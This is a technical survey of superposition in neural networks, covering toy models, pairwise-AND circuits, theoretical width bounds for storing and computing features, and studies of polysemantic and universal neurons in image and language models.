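This also explains why the ReLU output model shares dimensions when trained on the squared error and this network doesn't. That model's final ReLU can remove interference, but the final step here is linear, so all the interference counts toward the error. The factor of 28 is therefore a large advantage if missing one feature is much worse than producing many faint false signals. If only the total squared error matters, dropping half the features is as good or better.

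### What a network has to show

The history of the 50-neuron network suggests four requirements for computation in superposition.

- **The neurons have to compute nonlinear functions.** Copying the input is not enough, and neither is fitting a linear term that happens to be part of the target.
- **There have to be more functions than separate neurons could compute, each with a low error.** An average can hide 50 dropped features, so the errors of individual features matter.
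- **The network has to beat the best solution without sharing**, on the same target, at the same sparsity and with the same loss. That solution may include tricks such as a constant offset.
- **The shared neurons have to do the computing.** An intervention such as the codeword swap can test this more directly than a low loss.

The network trained on the fourth power of the error meets all four requirements. However, its main results are for a single sparsity, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked only that the errors were evenly spread in larger networks with 1,000 features and 500 neurons. The absolute-value network clearly meets the first requirement, and its weights show that it computes with shared neurons, but it lacks the comparison with a solution that doesn't share neurons.

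### Codes that work like a Bloom filter

Binary codes can also arise under an ordinary loss. Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, trained a one-layer ReLU network on a task that resembles the last step of a language model. The input is a weighted sum of vectors for a few tokens from a large vocabulary. Whatever these weights are, the network has to give those tokens equal probability and all others zero. It therefore has to compute whether each token is present, which is a nonlinear function of the token's weight. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

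The trained network gave each token a sparse binary code, much like the codewords described above. The hidden layer approximately marks every position that belongs to the code of at least one input token. A token then receives a high probability if all the positions in its own code are marked. A Bloom filter, a data structure that records which items are in a set, works the same way. Suppose the input tokens have the codes {1, 4, 7} and {2, 4, 9}. The hidden layer then marks positions 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9, and both tokens receive a high probability. A token with the code {1, 2, 9} would also receive a high probability, although it was not in the input.

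Gibson found such false positives in the trained network. They were rare, and when one occurred, the extra token received about the same probability as the real ones. Tokens with all but one position of their code covered received much less. The network's answer is usually almost exact and occasionally includes a wrong token, whereas most toy models of superposition always have many small false signals. Overlap between the codes of the input tokens makes false positives less likely, because fewer positions are marked and another token is less likely to have its whole code covered by accident.

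The large input weights and the large output weights formed exactly the same pattern of tokens and neurons, as this account predicts. But the account does not fully explain why the probabilities of the input tokens are so nearly equal. Gibson also says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters.

### Logic formulas and pairwise ANDs

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), Adler, Alistarh and Shavit found shared codes in networks trained on logic formulas. One network had 16 true-or-false inputs, 16 hidden neurons and a single output. The inputs formed eight pairs, and the correct output was "true" if both inputs in at least one pair were true. In the trained network, the two inputs in a pair had positive weights on nearly the same neurons. For example, inputs 3 and 11 shared six neurons. Negative biases kept these neurons from responding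 strongly unless both inputs were true, so each neuron computed a soft version of AND.

One of the six, neuron 4, responded to four different pairs, so its activation alone could not distinguish them. When inputs 3 and 4, which do not form a pair, were both true, they activated neurons 0 and 4, whereas a real pair such as 3 and 11 activated six neurons. Other neurons had negative weights to the output and counted as evidence against a pair. One of these, neuron 3, responded to inputs 3 and 4 together and lowered the output. For inputs 3 and 11, its two input weights had opposite signs and largely cancelled.

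The pattern was clear enough for Adler and colleagues to read the formula from the input weights alone. They took the absolute value of every weight, then paired each input with the one whose weights correlated most strongly with its own. When the network had enough training data to learn the formula well, this method recovered nearly all the pairs.

These networks show how shared neurons can compute ANDs, but they are weaker evidence that a layer can compute more functions than it has neurons. The example has eight pairs and 16 neurons, so every pair could have had its own neuron. Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping codes because there are many more of them than non-overlapping ones. In larger tests, with 32 inputs and four inputs to a clause, errors on the training data began when the number of clauses reached the number of neurons. The network also had only one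 output, which did not have to indicate which clause was true.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network to compute the AND of every pair of 100 true-or-false inputs, with a separate output for each of the 4,950 pairs. The network usually had 1,000 neurons, and a linear layer read the outputs from them. Exactly three inputs were true at a time. This made only three of the ANDs true, so Newgas weighted the loss to stop the network from outputting "false" for every pair.

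The solution looked nothing like a sparse code. Every neuron had a substantial weight on every input, and each neuron's weights took just two values, one positive and one negative, in an apparently random pattern. Typical values were 0.1 for about three quarters of the weights and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups according to their two weights. With a bias of 0.05, and leaving out the third true input, a neuron in each group has the following value:

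| Inputs that are true | Both weights positive (A) | Only the first positive (B) | Only the second positive (C) | Both negative (D) | 4(A − B − C + D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The combination in the last column is exactly the AND of the two inputs. A third true input adds noise to every neuron, but the output layer averages over all the neurons in each group. With 1,000 neurons, the expected group sizes are about 560, 190, 190 and 60. A different pair of inputs divides the same neurons into different groups, so every neuron contributes to every output. The network kept this arrangement even when it had enough neurons to give each pair its own. Newgas estimates that this arrangement causes less error than sparse hand-built circuits when few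 inputs are true. When ten or more inputs were true at once, training began to produce cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs instead of computing their AND.

The network computes 4,950 functions with 1,000 neurons, but much of this is due to the output layer, which has about ten million weights. When Newgas fixed the hidden layer at random values and trained only the output layer, the readout followed a similar pattern. The two-valued weights reduced the loss only by a constant factor. A layer of random neurons already contains enough nonlinear mixtures of its inputs for a linear readout to approximate their ANDs. This makes trained networks harder to interpret when their purpose is unknown because, as Shi and colleagues point out, being able to read the AND of two features from a layer doesn't show that the network learned to compute it or that any later layer uses it.

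### Interference weights

Even if we knew every feature in two layers, it would be hard to tell which features one layer computes from the other. Features that share dimensions also share the weights that connect them, so some of the apparent connections between features are accidental. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They describe their results as preliminary and ask readers to treat all their claims with low confidence.

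The ReLU output model, for example, is meant to connect each feature to itself. The effective weight from feature j to output i is the dot product wᵢ · wⱼ. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the weights between different features cannot all be zero, and a researcher who treated each one as meaningful would count thousands of connections that serve no purpose in the task.

Olah and colleagues consider two ways to separate interference weights from real ones. The first compares each weight with its counterpart in an ideal network without superposition. The second removes one weight at a time and measures how the loss changes, since removing a real weight should raise the loss. They also trained the same model from two random starts. The real weights were consistently positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

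In this simple model, most interference weights are smaller than the real ones, so discarding small weights would remove many interference weights. That fails in a more complex model, where real and interference weights overlap in size. This model has 128 features in 16 dimensions and has to compute ReLU(Ax + v), where A connects different features. Measuring each weight's effect on the loss would still separate the two kinds, but the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features, so ten million features per layer would mean testing a hundred trillion weights. Olah and colleagues therefore looked for easier ways to tell whether a weight is real, such as measuring its average effect on the output or how often it has an effect. In the toy model, these measures could identify weights that together accounted for much of the benefit to the loss, but they missed some real weights.

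## What can be proved about storing and computing with overlapping features

If its assumptions hold, a proof can set a limit for every network of a given width, not just for particular trained networks. The limits on how many functions m neurons can compute are much tighter than those on how many features m dimensions can store.

### How close many directions must come

Suppose that all n feature directions have length 1. Their squared dot products, summed over all ordered pairs, come to at least n(n − m)/m, as the section on shapes explained. Dividing by the number of ordered pairs, n(n − 1), gives the lowest possible average. The largest overlap must be at least the square root of that average:

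largest |wᵢ · wⱼ| ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))).

The Welch bound is a lower limit on the largest overlap between any two directions in a set. For 10,000 directions in 100 dimensions it is 0.0995, so at least one pair must overlap by about 0.1. With a million directions the bound is still only about 0.1. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that an arrangement meets the bound exactly only if it is a tight frame whose overlaps all have the same size. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, meet it with overlaps of size 0.5.

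The Welch bound is a minimum, and it doesn't show that 10,000 directions can actually do so well in 100 dimensions. Random directions provide a guarantee. Garg and colleagues set each coordinate of each direction to 1/√m or −1/√m by a coin flip. The dot product of two such directions is the average of m independent values of 1 or −1, so it is usually small. The probability that it exceeds μ in size is at most 2e^(−mμ²/2). Adding this up over all pairs shows that every overlap is below μ, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

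m ≥ (2/μ²)(2 log n + log(1/δ)).

Logarithms are natural unless marked otherwise. For μ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, 10,000 directions need about 4,600 dimensions and a billion directions need about 9,200. Doubling the width here makes room for 100,000 times as many directions, because their number grows exponentially with width. In 100 dimensions, the same formula guarantees only that 10,000 random directions overlap by less than 0.68.

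### Directions that cancel

Even when feature directions are as far apart as possible, a decoder may be unable to recover the amount of each feature from their sum. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by giving red, green and blue three directions 120 degrees apart, which cancel when added in equal amounts. White, with all three colours at full strength, therefore has the same activations as black. A salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) has the same activations as a dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0), because it is the dark red plus 2/3 of every colour.

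No decoder can tell these colours apart, because they produce the same activations. But if at most two of the three colours can be present, the activations determine the amounts exactly. The number of features that fit into a layer therefore depends on which features can occur together, on the decoder, and on how much error is allowed.

### One linear decoder

Garg and colleagues prove how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear probe per feature to recover that feature's value to within ε on every allowed input. In an allowed input, at most k of the n features are active, with values between −1 and 1.

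A width of order k² log n is enough to keep the error in reading any feature below a fixed ε when k of the n features are active. If all directions have length 1 and overlap by less than ε/k, then k active features can disturb any reading by less than k × ε/k = ε. Setting μ = ε/k in the formula above gives a width at which random directions achieve this, with 1/μ² becoming k²/ε². For a fixed k, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the width.

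They also prove that no choice of directions and probes can do much better, because the width m must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k). The proof considers the n-by-n matrix of dot products between probes and directions. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most m. By a theorem of Noga Alon, if the rank is too low, some off-diagonal entry must be large, which means that one feature interferes strongly with the reading of another.

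A contradiction requires more than one such pair, so Garg and colleagues apply Alon's theorem to every group of about n/(4k) features. If the layer is too narrow, each group contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then implies that some probe picks up interference of more than ε/k from each of at least 2k other features. At least k of these push the reading in the same direction. An input that activates those k features makes the reading wrong by more than ε.

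Adding a bias and an activation function to each probe doesn't remove the limit. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for features that are either on or off, when each probe only has to detect whether its feature is on.

Feature directions don't have to be nearly perpendicular either. Garg and colleagues start with nearly perpendicular directions, then add one long vector to every feature direction and a second long vector to every probe. All the directions now point almost the same way, and so do all the probes, yet the readings stay accurate for the same reason as in the "cat" and "happy" example. But if every direction and probe has a length close to 1, accurate readings require different features to have nearly perpendicular directions.

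### Sparse optimization and typical inputs

A nonlinear decoder needs far fewer dimensions. Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, had established this by 2006. Of all the sets of feature values that would produce the observed activations, the decoder outputs the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. If the feature directions are suitable, as random directions are with high probability, this exactly recovers every input with at most k of the n features active, from a width of order k log(n/k). Shi and colleagues point out that keeping the directions far apart doesn't guarantee recovery, since it fails for the three colour directions even though they are as far apart as possible.

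The linear bound is more relevant to what the next layer's neurons can use immediately. But it has a factor of k² because it requires accuracy on every input, even when all the active features interfere in the same direction. On a typical input, positive and negative interference partly cancel, so k terms of size μ add up to about √k × μ instead of k × μ.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, uses this cancellation to show that a linear decoder needs a width of only about k log n for typical inputs. The proof fixes which features are active and draws the directions at random. Without noise, all readings are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

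m ≥ (2k/ε²) log(2n/δ).

The table compares the results for a million features with 20 active at a time, leaving out constant factors.

| Decoder | Inputs | Width | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear decoder | Every input | k² log n | 5,500 |
| One linear decoder | Typical inputs | k log n | 280 |
| Sparse optimization | Every input | k log(n/k) | 220 |

The constants are large. For an error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1 percent, Vompa's formula gives about 3,100 dimensions, and the random construction for every input gives about 103,000.

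Vompa's result assumes that the features' directions are independent of which features are active. This assumption fails in trained toy models, where features that often occur together end up in particular arrangements. Interference between them could be lower or higher than with random directions. Vompa also points out that transformers, the usual architecture for language models, can decode features iteratively and nonlinearly over several layers. A language model might therefore use features that a linear probe can't read accurately.

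Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap for the decoder in the ReLU output model when it must identify exactly which on/off features are active. If features are active at random and their directions form a nearly tight frame with small overlaps, the decoder can succeed with up to about m/log n features active on average, where m is the number of dimensions and n is the number of features. If it must succeed on every possible input, the limit is about √m, even for tight frames whose overlaps are all equal. With 10,000 dimensions and a million features, these values are roughly 720 and 100, again ignoring constant factors.

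### A circuit for the AND of every pair

Computing with features is harder to analyse than storing them, and most proofs concern one function, the AND of two true-or-false features. A single ReLU neuron can compute it as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Giving every pair of n features its own neuron takes n(n − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 features.

Hänni and colleagues, in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, construct a layer that shares its neurons among all the pairs when at most k features are active:

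1. Connect each neuron to a random selection of the inputs, with weight 1 for each connection.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. It then outputs zero unless at least two of its inputs are true.
3. To read the AND of two inputs, average the neurons that connect to both of them.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each connects to each input with probability 0.1. On average, 100 neurons connect to both input 1 and input 2. About ten of those also connect to input 3, and about one connects to both 3 and 4. The reading for "1 and 2" is then as follows:

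| True inputs | Response of the 100 neurons | Reading | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | None responds | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | All output 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | Ten output 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | One outputs 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 90 output 1 and ten output 2 | 1.1 | 1 |

Each pair of inputs has a different set of about 100 neurons, so the same layer works for every pair. Errors arise when some of those neurons also connect to other true inputs, and the errors stay small only if few inputs are true.

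In the proof, the connection probability is log² n/√m. Each pair then has about log⁴ n neurons in common, so it is very unlikely that any pair has none. The share of those neurons that also connect to a given third input is log² n/√m, which falls as the layer gets wider. For a fixed k, the error is about log⁴ n/√m. Keeping it below ε requires a width of order log⁸ n/ε².

For very large n, this is far smaller than n², but at realistic sizes it is still very large. Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ n is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. Dividing by ε² with ε = 0.1 gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as one neuron per pair. The theorem leaves the constant factor open, so this figure is not an estimate of what a circuit needs, and a less conservative design could need far fewer neurons. But the theorem doesn't show that sharing saves any neurons at this size.

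The inputs in this version are separate numbers, one for each feature. If they arrive in superposition, the layer has to read them approximately first, and each neuron adds up small reading errors from many features. Hänni and colleagues prove that a width of about √n/ε² is then enough, apart from powers of log n. (Their abstract gives the larger width n^(2/3), which is also what their deep circuits need.)

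### Errors that build up with depth

In a deep circuit, each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, so it adds its own errors to any it receives. In the worst case, the total error grows exponentially with depth.

Hänni and colleagues first show that the readings need a clear gap between true and false. Even if a plane separates the inputs that have a feature from those that don't, some inputs may lie arbitrarily close to the plane. The output of a ReLU layer changes only gradually with its input, so it can't differ much between two nearly identical inputs. For two such features, there may be no layer that makes their AND separable. The circuits therefore require each reading to be within ε of 0 or 1.

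They then place a correction layer after each computing layer. Every feature has a random set of neurons, with a sign of 1 or −1 for each. The correction layer reads all the features, adds the signs of each active feature to its neurons, and rounds every neuron to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. Without errors each sum would be a whole number, so rounding removes any error smaller than 1/3. A few ReLUs can do the rounding. For example,

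3 ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 ReLU(x − 2/3)

turns 0.2 into 0 and 0.9 into 1. Rounding gives a wrong value where the signs of active features add up to more than 2 or less than −2, but this is rare when few features are active. The readings after correction are still not perfect, because the random sets overlap, but the remaining error no longer depends on how many layers came before.

Correction works only if the incoming errors are small enough, which limits how narrow the network can be. For a fixed k, a computing layer of width m leaves errors of about 1/√m, and the correction layer tolerates errors up to about m^(1/4)/√n. This requires n ≤ m^(3/2), so the width must be at least about n^(2/3), or 10,000 neurons for a million features, ignoring logarithmic factors. For general k, Hänni and colleagues state that a circuit with n features in each layer needs a network of width about n^(2/3)k² and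 twice the depth, and that the network is correct for all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the argument for this result as a proof sketch with draft supporting material, so it is less secure than the result for a single layer.

### Why computing a chosen list costs more

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a lower bound for a different task, in which a network receives superposed features and must compute a chosen list of N pairwise ANDs. The architecture is fixed, and only the weights can change between lists.

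The lower bound on the number of weights comes from counting the functions a network might have to compute. There are N! ways to order N pairs of inputs, and each order is a different function because at least one output must compute the AND of a different pair. Different functions need different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(N!) bits, which is of order N log N. For a million ANDs, this is 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that takes 2.3 million weights, or one square layer of about 1,500 neurons.

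A network with m neurons and a fixed number of layers has on the order of m² weights. If each weight also has a fixed number of bits, the network needs at least about √(N log N) neurons to compute N such functions, so m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m of them. Adler and Shavit describe this as the first limit on features in superposition that isn't exponential in the number of neurons.

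The limit holds even if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. Shi and colleagues explain that the fraction refers to inputs in which the two members of a listed pair are true and no other features are. If it covered all inputs with two true features, a network could often succeed on a short list by always answering "false".

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the limit, with about √N × log N neurons and a fixed number of layers. It is exact when at most two features are active, and its outputs are again in superposition, so another such network can use them. For most pairs, it works like this:

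1. Give each AND in the list its own random set of neurons.
2. Send both of its inputs to that set.
3. Use a bias of −1, so that these neurons respond fully only when both inputs are true.
4. Average over the set, write the results into a new superposed code, and remove the remaining noise by thresholding.

Inputs that occur in many of the listed ANDs would cause too much interference this way, so each of them gets one random set that all its pairs reuse, much as in Hänni and colleagues' work. Allowing k active features multiplies the width by about k2ᵏ log n. With ten active features, k2ᵏ alone is 10,240, so this construction is practical only for extremely sparse inputs.

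For a fixed k, storing which of N features are active takes only about log N dimensions, which is exponentially less than √N. Storage takes so few because it can use almost any set of nearly perpendicular directions, while computation has to combine particular inputs for each output. The weights have to encode those combinations, and a wider layer can encode more of them.

The circuit of Hänni and colleagues is consistent with this limit, even though it makes about n²/2 ANDs readable with a number of neurons that grows only as a power of log n, while √N would be roughly n. It always computes the ANDs of all pairs, so its weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute. The linear readouts, which determine which pair each output reports, are also outside the layer and don't count towards its width. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that an earlier construction by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni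 uses fewer neurons than their limit allows, which is possible because its inputs and outputs are not in superposition.

Shi and colleagues add that the difference between approximate and exact outputs can't explain the gap, since a threshold of 1/2 turns any reading with an error below 1/2 into an exact answer. In the deep circuits, where each layer has to pass on a specified set of n outputs, the width of n^(2/3) is above the limit of about √n. A trained network computes one particular function, so how far the limit applies depends on how much information is needed to describe that function.

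### Average errors and whole inputs

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that keeping the average number of errors low can require a wider layer than getting every output right on most inputs, even though it sounds like a weaker requirement.

They store n on/off features in random directions and activate k of them at random. Each pair has its own output unit, which adds the readings of the two features and answers "true" if the sum exceeds a threshold. Without interference the sum would be 0, 1 or 2, so 3/2 is a natural threshold. They count only the width of the stored vector, so their results don't conflict with the limit on neurons. When log k is much smaller than log n, the required widths are:

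| Requirement | Threshold of 3/2 | Best common threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The expected number of errors approaches zero | 16k log n | 4k log n |
| The probability that every output is correct approaches one | 8k log n | 2k log n |

The gap arises because the outputs share readings. If interference makes one inactive feature's reading unusually high, the outputs for many of the pairs that combine it with an active feature can be wrong at once. Suppose one input in a million causes ten million errors and the others cause none. The average is then ten errors per input, although the network is completely correct on 99.9999 percent of inputs.

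Li and colleagues ran a simulation with 1024⁶⁴ features, far more than any real network has, of which 1,024 were active. Every output was correct in all 4,096 random draws, yet the expected number of errors, which they calculated separately, was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. With 1024⁴ features, about a trillion, the gap was smaller but still present.

The paper describes the two requirements geometrically. If interference were independent across pairs, its extreme values would fill a ball. Because the pairs share readings, the extreme values fill a box inside that ball, and a narrower layer can keep every output correct.

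The choice of threshold matters even more. There are many more inactive features than active ones, so the most extreme readings among inactive features are larger, and a threshold somewhat above 3/2 prevents more errors. In simulations with a trillion features, such a threshold made every output correct in 3,984 of 4,096 draws, compared with 2 draws for a threshold of 3/2 at the same width. If someone chose the active features to cause as much interference as possible, the required width would rise to about k² log n, the same order as for storage with a linear decoder.

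### Readable outputs and trained networks

Hänni and colleagues prove that a ReLU layer with random, normally distributed weights and no biases makes ANDs readable with high probability, even without a designed circuit. For a fixed k, the required width is about 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

As in Newgas's trained network, the readout compares neurons whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign with neurons whose weights have opposite signs. When both inputs are true, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and weights with opposite signs partly cancel. The ReLU passes on only the positive sums, so the same-sign group has a higher average output. If either input is false, the two groups have the same average, and subtracting one from the other gives approximately zero.

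The proof confirms that an AND can be readable from a network that neither learned it nor uses it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that the same effect could explain why Samuel Marks was able to read arbitrary exclusive-or combinations ("one or the other but not both") from language models. They urge similar caution about features found by sparse autoencoders. Showing that a model uses a feature requires evidence from its later computation, such as how the output changes when the feature is changed.

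The constructions also don't show whether training would produce them, because their designers choose the weights, and usually the readouts, with full knowledge of the features. Evidence from small trained networks is mixed. The networks that Adler, Alistarh and Shavit trained on logic formulas resemble the construction of Adler and Shavit, but the dense weights that Newgas found for the AND of every pair look nothing like sparse random connections. Shi and colleagues conclude that researchers still don't know which tasks and training methods produce such circuits.

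## Single neurons in trained vision and language models

Researchers don't know a trained network's features in advance, but they can examine individual neurons to see whether each responds to one thing or several. They began with image classifiers, where a person can look at the pictures that activate a neuron and often see at once what they have in common.

### Curve detectors and the cat-and-car neuron

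Some of the best evidence for monosemantic neurons comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier in which Olah and colleagues first described superposition. One of its early layers has a family of neurons that respond to curved lines, each at a different orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied one of these neurons, 3b:379, which is active in 11 percent of cases.

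The researchers sampled images from every level of activation. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong orientation and images without a curve. Strong activations almost always came from curves. Weak activations, which are far more common, were less clear. When images are weighted by how strongly they activate the neuron, curves and imperfect curves make up 55 percent of the total. The researchers attributed the rest to noise and labeling errors. When they traced the activations to neurons in the layer below, many of the seemingly unrelated images turned out to contain faint curves.

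Artificial drawings gave cleaner results. Simple curves with the right orientation and curvature activated the neuron up to 24 standard deviations more than the average image did. Angles activated it less, but the response grew as the researchers rounded their corners. When they rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the next one in the family started.

The weights are consistent with this account. Olah and colleagues found that a curve detector has positive weights from simpler curve detectors, arranged along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a network built by hand on the same principle. Its curve neurons respond much like the learned ones across a range of sizes and orientations. These findings make a second meaning unlikely but do not exclude one, and Cammarata and colleagues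 claim only that any second function would have to be rare.

Neuron 4e:55, in a later layer of InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To test whether it detects some overlooked visual property that cats and cars share, researchers generated images that activate it as strongly as possible. The images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common element. Such neurons make a network's connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections between features.

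### A whole layer of ResNet-50

Two neurons are too few to estimate how common each kind is. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) examined all 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, another image classifier. For each neuron, they took the 100 test images that activated it most and cropped each image to the part that mattered for the activation. They then measured how similar the crops were using CLIP, a separate model that turns images into vectors, and used an algorithm to divide each neuron's crops into two groups. If the crops are much more alike within groups than between them, the neuron probably has at least two meanings.

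Most neurons showed only a modest difference, but a few hundred showed a large one. One of these responds to printed letters and to orcas, and another to badgers and to ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. The measure varies continuously, so the count depends on the cutoff. The researchers picked five neurons at random to illustrate their method and described three of them as polysemantic.

CLIP can also be unreliable for deciding what counts as one feature. One neuron responded to toy windmills and dog ears, which CLIP put in separate groups. Dreyer and colleagues think the neuron detects triangular shapes, which would make it monosemantic.

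Their main aim was to split polysemantic neurons. For each of the 100 images, they calculated how much every neuron in the layer below contributed to the neuron's activation, and grouped the images by these contributions. These groups matched visual similarity better than groups based on activations in the neuron's own layer. This suggests that a neuron's two meanings often reach it through different inputs, so the network computes them separately before combining them.

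### Word pairs in language models

In language models, it is harder to see what the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron have in common. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) therefore chose features first, then looked for neurons that respond to them. They collected more than 100 features in ten categories, including the language of a text, parts of speech and facts about people. For each feature, they trained sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that can use at most k neurons from a layer, or a single neuron when k = 1. They studied seven models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

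One category consisted of 21 compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors". A language model receives each term as separate tokens, which its early layers have to combine. For every term, the researchers found many neurons that distinguished it almost perfectly from text containing only one of its two words. But on a wider range of text, these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

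A model can still recognize a phrase by combining several polysemantic neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security" but mostly not to either word alone. Each also responds to unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. These phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the text. The codewords in small networks work similarly.

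Compound terms suit this arrangement because two of them cannot end on the same token. They are therefore never active together, which avoids the kind of interference that is most harmful in toy models. Gurnee and colleagues also worked out that a neuron that detects many phrases this way should have large input weights and a large negative bias. They found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers. This evidence is indirect because the prediction comes from an idealized model of how such neurons work.

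Neurons would also be polysemantic if features were perpendicular to each other but rotated relative to the neurons. To test this explanation, the researchers compared the 50 most predictive neurons in a layer with the 50 most predictive random mixtures of neurons. The individual neurons predicted the compound terms better, so they are not just an arbitrary set of axes.

A feature can require several neurons to predict without being in superposition. A model might represent "living female soccer player" with separate monosemantic neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". A probe with one neuron would do badly and a probe with three would do well, just as for "social security". The compound terms differ because their individual neurons also respond to unrelated phrases.

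### Context neurons

The same study found neurons that seem to respond to a single feature, mostly in middle layers. These context neurons are active throughout a certain type of text, such as French, Go code or US patent documents. One neuron in the billion-parameter model responds to the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use it.

Gurnee and colleagues tested what these neurons do by setting one at a time to zero. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, removing a French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 percent on average. In the largest, with about 524,000 neurons, removing a single context neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 percent. The loss on other kinds of text barely changed. These figures measure how much a model depends on one neuron, not how monosemantic the neuron is, because a neuron could respond only to French and still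 matter little if other neurons carry the same information.

The researchers think the context neurons are monosemantic but say this is extremely difficult to prove. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text, and many of the code neurons stop responding inside comments. Whether these are exceptions depends on how one defines "French" or "code". Rare features make proof even harder, because a random sample of text may not contain them.

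A neuron can score well as a detector of one feature and still activate mostly on something else. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations across the whole dataset. The rest came from section headings, which hardly affected the score because they are a small fraction of all text that isn't a title.

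Larger models did not always have more neurons dedicated to single features. Programming languages and facts about people needed fewer neurons per feature as models grew, while parts of speech and compound terms needed about the same number. Some features may need more neurons in a larger model. For example, a small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouted text.

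### Neurons that recur between training runs

If a neuron represents something important, it might appear again when the same model is trained from a different random start. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for such neurons in five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starts. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and, for each neuron in one model, found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. They then subtracted the best correlation with a random mixture of neurons, to remove correlation that has nothing to do with single neurons. A neuron counted as universal if the average difference was above 0.5.

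In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3 percent. The share was 1.26 percent in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 4.16 percent in the small GPT-2. The researchers acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary.

Universal neurons usually had a clear meaning. Some responded to one word, some to a comma in the previous position, and others to medical text or to places in Canada. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responded most to the letter itself and less to words beginning with it. Universal neurons also tended to be inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as expected if each detects a single sparse feature. The other neurons' inputs to the activation function were nearly normally distributed, as a sum of many unrelated contributions would be.

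Many universal neurons had near duplicates in the same model, which seems wasteful if each represents one feature. The researchers suggest that the duplicates may respond to the same frequent feature but to different rare ones. If so, even some of the neurons that most clearly seem to represent a single feature are polysemantic.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more numerous, especially in deeper layers. Over 80 percent were still universal at later checkpoints. Removing them significantly raised the loss, so the models use them.

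### What the top examples hide

Most neuron studies begin with the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, but these can be unrepresentative. When Gurnee and colleagues searched ten billion tokens for the strongest activations of the "prime factors" neuron, 16 of the top 20 came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only this list might well have concluded that the neuron detects a German word fragment.

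Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the top examples also depend on the dataset. They studied BERT, a language model from Google, using about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. Among sentences from the question site Quora, one unit in the last layer responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, its top examples described historical events on particular dates, and among sentences from novels, they fitted neither description. On average, a unit showed 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

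They also tested how informative it is to find a pattern in a set of sentences. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences and recorded whether the sentences in each set had something in common. Some sets were the top examples for one of BERT's units, others were the top examples for a random direction, and the rest were random sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set contained top examples or random sentences.

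| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a unit | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
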